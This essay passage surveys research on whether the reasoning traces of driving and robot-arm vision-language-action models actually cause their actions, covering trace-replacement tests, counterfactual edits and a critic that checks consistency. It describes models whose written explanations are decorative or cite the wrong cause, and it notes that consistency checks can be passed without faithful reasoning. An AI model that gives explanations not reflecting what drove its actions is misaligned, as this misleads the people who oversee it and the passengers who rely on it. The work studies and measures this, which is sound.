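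Even if the wrapper is trained to recognise the concepts, its output stage might still respond to the wrong ones, so the researchers added penalties to enforce three conditions. Changing an absent concept should not change the command, the concepts that are present should be enough to produce the right command, and the effects of separate concepts should add up. To check the result, they swapped concept values between similar flight situations and measured how much each swap changed the command.

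The concepts that were present accounted for 94.5 per cent of the total effect, or 88.1 per cent without the extra penalties. In an earlier wrapper by Kenny and colleagues, they accounted for only 50.0 per cent, the share expected if all four concepts always mattered equally. Yet the earlier wrapper identified the type of pursuit correctly 91 per cent of the time and the vertical movement 98 per cent, so it could correctly display "climb" while the concept for "dive" influenced the command just as much.

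Mistakes in the training labels can cause a similar problem. In a separate test, wrong labels for 10 per cent of the data cut the share of the effect from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent. The accuracy of the concepts hardly changed, so checking only whether the displayed concepts were correct would not have revealed the problem.

The percentages are averages over many situations, but an engineer could explain a single command by removing one concept and recalculating. The explanation might not be very informative, because "It pitched up because of *climb*" almost just describes the command and doesn't explain what in the other aircraft's movement activated the concept.

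"Lead pursuit" is also close to a discrete reason only if the wrapper flies the aircraft, because the wrapper is another surrogate if the original policy stays in control.

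## Robot models that write out their reasoning

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car looking for the way out of an underground car park. At a junction, its driving model writes that a sign points right to the exit and that left turns are prohibited, so the car should turn right. It then outputs the command to turn right. The model is a vision-language-action model like those in the previous section, but it also produces a reasoning trace, a text stating why it acts. The trace is a discrete reason, which the walking policy lacks, only if the text helped to produce the command.

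### Before or after the decision

These models produce their output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything that came before it. Let v be the image, i the instruction, r the trace and d the decision. A model that thinks before it acts computes

P(r, d | v, i) = P(r | v, i) × P(d | r, v, i)

A model that decides first and explains afterwards computes

P(r, d | v, i) = P(d | v, i) × P(r | d, v, i)

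In the first formula, the decision depends on r, so the text can be a cause of it. But the decision also depends directly on the image, so the network might make it without using the text. In the second formula, the decision comes before the text, so the text can't have caused it. Training the network to write such texts can still affect later decisions, because the same weights produce both.

Models usually learn from traces that explain somebody else's actions. *R³* (2026) describes a method in which the language model Gemini writes a rationale for an expert's instruction to a robot after the instruction has been given. The paper compares these rationales with reasoning recorded by the person who collected the data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents an NVIDIA driving model, criticises some earlier traces for citing events that happened after the decision, and restricts its own to causes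 visible at the time of the decision. A model trained on such texts learns what an annotator would write about a scene, which may not be what its own decision depends on.

### Replacing the trace

Lin and colleagues tested whether the text matters by replacing it. In the navigation task, their model chooses a direction in an underground car park. In the path task, it gives five points for the car to drive through on the way to a target, such as a parked car.

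The first test kept each image the same but replaced a think-first model's reasoning trace with a fixed passage. For navigation, the passage describes a right-turn exit sign and concludes that the car should turn right. The model's F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. Because the images and weights were unchanged, the replaced text caused the drop.

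In the second test, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own trace but reversed the direction in its conclusion, and the score fell to 16.80 per cent. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't just copy direction words, but the test can't rule out copying, because a model that copied the last direction word would have failed in the same way.

One of their altered traces also shows that the test reveals little about the reasons cited. The trace mentions a left-turn sign for the lift, then concludes that the car should turn right. The image and the mention of the sign both favoured turning left, yet the low score suggests that the model usually followed the conclusion. So the conclusion caused the command, but the test doesn't show that the sign caused the conclusion. Removing the sign from the image and letting the model write a new trace could test that.

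In the path task, the same replacements had little effect. The average distance between the planned and correct points rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the fixed passage and to 1.88 with reversed directions, although some traces contained no direction to reverse.

### Measuring what the image and the text contribute

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the image and the trace each raise the probability of the correct decision d:

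c_v = log P(d | v, i) − log P(d | black image, i)

c_r = log P(d | v, i, r) − log P(d | v, i, blank text)

The blank text is as long as the trace it replaces. A positive value means that the image or trace supports the correct decision, zero means that it makes no difference, and a negative value means that it gets in the way. These are the results for navigation:

| Training | Order when tested | F1 (%) | Image, c_v | Trace, c_r |
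| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No traces | Decision only | 73.49 | – | – |
| Think first | Think first | 72.14 | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide first | Decide first | 74.50 | 1.27 | – |
| Half of each | Think first | 71.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Half of each | Decide first | 74.04 | 1.85 | – |

If the logarithms are natural, a c_r of 1.81 means that the trace makes the correct decision about six times as probable. The image's score of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of only 1.3, but the image also shapes what the model writes, and this measure may not capture that influence. The measure also uses black images and blank text, which are unlike normal inputs. Lin and colleagues use the numbers only to compare conditions, and describe c_v as an association rather than a strictly causal contribution.

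The model that gave its decision before its reasoning scored 2.36 points higher than the one that reasoned first. Lin and colleagues warn that this difference doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two models were also trained on differently ordered examples. The model trained on half of each set is better evidence because it can answer in either order with the same weights. It scored 2.33 points higher when it gave its decision first. Lin and colleagues also describe a test that makes a model trained to reason first give its decision first, and controls with random or irrelevant traces, but they report no results for either.

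Thinking first isn't always a handicap. It raised the score of the least trained version of the model from 63.73 to 68.89 per cent. For the strongest version, Lin and colleagues prepared shorter training traces that linked each relevant cue to the decision. With these, thinking first scored 73.85 per cent in navigation, and its path error of 1.74 metres was better than the 1.80 for deciding first. (The decide-first model had learned from the original, wordier traces.)

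Deciding first also beat training without traces, even though the text came too late to influence the decision, so the traces must have helped by changing the weights during training. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning helps robot arms when it shapes a model's internal representations, not simply because the text is longer or more explicit. In Lin and colleagues' test with a simulated arm, OpenVLA completed 67.1 per cent of attempts when it thought first and 69.2 per cent when it decided first.

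### Models that mostly ignore their text

Other driving models depend much less on what they write. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* changed the meaning of traces from four models, for example from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude sensitivity to wording. The largest remaining effect, in Alpamayo-1.5, was an average shift of 0.64 metres in the planned path. Blanking the cameras shifted the path five times as far. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more to deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler than to changing its meaning.

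The researchers also checked whether each model's path went in the direction given in its text. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases. But rewriting its stated decision moved the path only about 8 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the image, not because the text controls the path.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. It was the most sensitive to changes in meaning, but its path went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes. Part of this mismatch may come from measuring direction by the side on which the path ended. On a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started.

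*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a harsher test that paired the same scene with reasoning traces calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The model planned nearly identical paths as long as it had either camera images or the car's recent motion, and the paper calls the text "functionally decorative". *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) treats whether a program can correct a faulty trace and whether the correction changes the action as separate questions. In one of its examples, correcting a false claim barely changes the robot's planned movements.

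These results may be consistent with the collapse in Lin and colleagues' navigation task. The command in that task is a few words long and repeats the conclusion of the trace. The other driving studies measured paths, and Lin and colleagues' replacements had little effect on paths either. A sentence can determine whether a car goes left or right, but a path also depends on exact distances and speeds that the text rarely gives.

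Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) make a similar point about robot arms in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*. One written step, such as finishing a subtask, covers many short bursts of movement and gives little guidance about the next burst. Their model instead reasons with lists of numbers that it never turns into text, so a person can't read its reasoning. On a benchmark with altered tasks and scenes, it averaged 64.0 per cent, compared with 58.0 for π0.5.

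### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves a robot's actions. Text can be functional without being faithful. For instance, a longer trace might let a model do more computation and choose a good action, even if the trace cites the wrong cause.

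They define faithfulness by intervention. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a named manoeuvre (z₃), such as lane keeping or turning right, and then outputs a path a. Suppose someone overwrites the justification with a different one, z₂′. The trace is faithful if

P(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = Σ P(z₃ | z₂′) P(a | z₃)

where o is what the model observes and the sum is over the possible manoeuvres. Since o doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the images can affect the path only through the text. The same must hold for changes to the other steps. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the images would have led it to stay in its lane.

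Taken literally, this definition is too strict. Someone who has decided to turn right still needs to see the road to avoid the kerb, and so does a self-driving car. Showing that the justification helped to cause the manoeuvre would be enough to cite it as a reason in Davidson's sense.

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether reasoning and driving improve together. On 200 samples, they compared a version of Alpamayo trained only on examples with one that was then trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each text fit the scene. The researchers also checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

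Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably when it also improved the text. But it often improved the path when the text was no better or was worse, so better driving doesn't require better text. The comparison can't show whether the text affected the path, because nobody changed the text while keeping everything else the same.

### Pinocchio, a critic for reasoning traces

Because it would be impractical to run interventions throughout training, Foutter and colleagues check the consistency of the output instead. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge five things:

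- whether the scene description fits the image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the justification directly

Pinocchio is a small vision-language model trained on traces that Gemini had labelled, some of them containing deliberate errors. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's accuracy on 250 withheld examples was 87 per cent, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

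They then used Pinocchio's judgements as part of the reward for training a driving model on American scenes. The table shows how it did on about 20,000 German scenes, compared with models trained in other ways:

| Training | Path error (metres) | Passed all five checks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert traces | 4.28 | 57.5 |
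| Reward including Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Consistency was 4 percentage points higher with Pinocchio than with the reward for expert-like reasoning, and 18 points higher than with the reward for an accurate path, though path error was slightly larger. Gemini judged these results and had also provided the labels that trained the critic, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini rates highly.

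Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks if the judge were perfect, but they stress that passing them doesn't prove that a model is faithful. A model can write a consistent trace and still compute its path without using the text. For example, the driving network that relied on its dashboard light could pass every check by citing a pedestrian whenever one was in view as it braked.

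This is a practical concern because of how Gemini wrote the traces used to train the driving model. Gemini was given the path the car took over the next six seconds and was instructed to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning that path.

In their last experiment, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 images, and then to judge the models' responses. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and correctly linked its path to it in about five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo-1.5, a 1.6-fold improvement.

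When text and path were scored separately, with Pinocchio the path responded appropriately to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, or about 21 of the 66. In roughly 16 of those 21, the trace explained the response wrongly or not at all, so a passenger who relied on the text would usually not have learned why the car reacted.

### Checking that actions match the text

A robot can also write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Do What You Say* with a model that controls a robot arm. On familiar tasks, the model's written plans were largely reliable, and most failures came from the movements. In one case, the model planned to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

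The proposed remedy is to check the movements before the robot makes them. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it generates ten candidate movements, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. The language model GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first candidate that passes. This raised success by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on new combinations of learned tasks.

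Wu and colleagues call a match between the plan and the outcome "faithfulness", but a movement can match a plan without having been caused by it. Their check does give the text a causal role. Suppose three of the ten candidate movements would pick up the soup and seven would pick up the cream cheese. Because the plan mentions the soup, the robot carries out one of the three. It can then truthfully report that it selected this movement because the movement matched the plan. If all ten would have picked up the soup, the check would not have affected which object the robot picked up.

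The experiments ran in simulation, where the program could try each movement in a copy of the robot's world. A physical robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings, and errors in either could lead the program to approve the wrong movement.

### A reason to cite or a report to test

If a model writes its text before choosing an action, and the action depends on that text, the robot can cite the text as a reason, much as SemaFORR can cite its Advisors. But a mistake in the text can then cause a mistake in the action, and writing it first delays the action. Lin and colleagues' traces average 130 tokens (words or parts of words) and a navigation command takes 3, so a model that gives the command first can give it about 44 times sooner.

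Deciding first protects the action from mistakes in the text, but the text then only reports a decision already made, like the shoppers' explanations of why they had chosen their stockings. The report may still be true, because if the exit sign caused the car to turn right, the model can write that afterwards. But Lin and colleagues' scores measure the quality of the decisions, so they don't show whether the explanations are true.

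To test such a report, engineers can change whatever it cites. If they erase the exit sign from the image and the car still turns right, the sign probably wasn't the reason, unless another cue would have been enough by itself. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting needs a second test, in which engineers replace the text and leave the image alone to see whether the text affects the action. "I turned because I read the sign" is well supported only if both changes alter what the car does.

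The researchers who altered the driving models' traces also erased objects that the traces named. The new traces consistently left out the erased objects, but the new paths didn't always match the new traces. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

### Reasoning models trained in simulation

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned from recorded driving or robot demonstrations, usually with reasoning written by someone else. The four-legged robot's walking policy produces no text, so it has no reasoning traces to test. The robot-arm model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) is a closer comparison to that policy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters to control robot arms,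 entirely in simulation and without demonstrations.

In each round, the model receives camera images, writes its reasoning and outputs the next position of the gripper. Conventional software then moves the gripper there. Successful attempts earn a reward of 1 and failed attempts earn 0. Training compares attempts at the same task and makes all the reasoning and commands from the successful ones more probable. On LIBERO, the model's success rate rose from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. On a physical two-armed robot that was new to it, the final model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the original model succeeded in none.

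This robot training rewards text that leads to success rather than text that resembles an annotator's explanation. The reasoning clearly affects success. When Tang and colleagues used a low-effort setting, which cut the reasoning from about 3,230 tokens per round to 860, success on LIBERO fell to 21.9 per cent. The reasoning helped much more here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the model could hardly do the tasks at all before this training.

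But the effort setting changes how much the model writes, not which reasons it gives, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. In one demonstration, the model had to find out whether a liquid was alkaline. It chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, and its stated reason was that phenolphthalein turns pink in alkaline solutions. To test that reason, researchers could replace "phenolphthalein" with "iodine" in it, let the model continue from there, and see which bottle it chooses. In a simulator, they could restore the same moment for every version of the text and let the arm finish the task, whereas the recorded scenes in Foutter and colleagues' driving tests can't respond to what the car does.

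Slow reasoning limits how far this approach can extend to walking robots. Even on fast hardware, each round of reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds. In that time, a walking policy that sends 50 commands a second would send 215. A reasoning model could choose where the robot goes while a faster policy moves its legs. If the written reasoning really determined the destination, the robot could cite it as a reason for going there but, as with a behaviour tree, not for swerving on the way.
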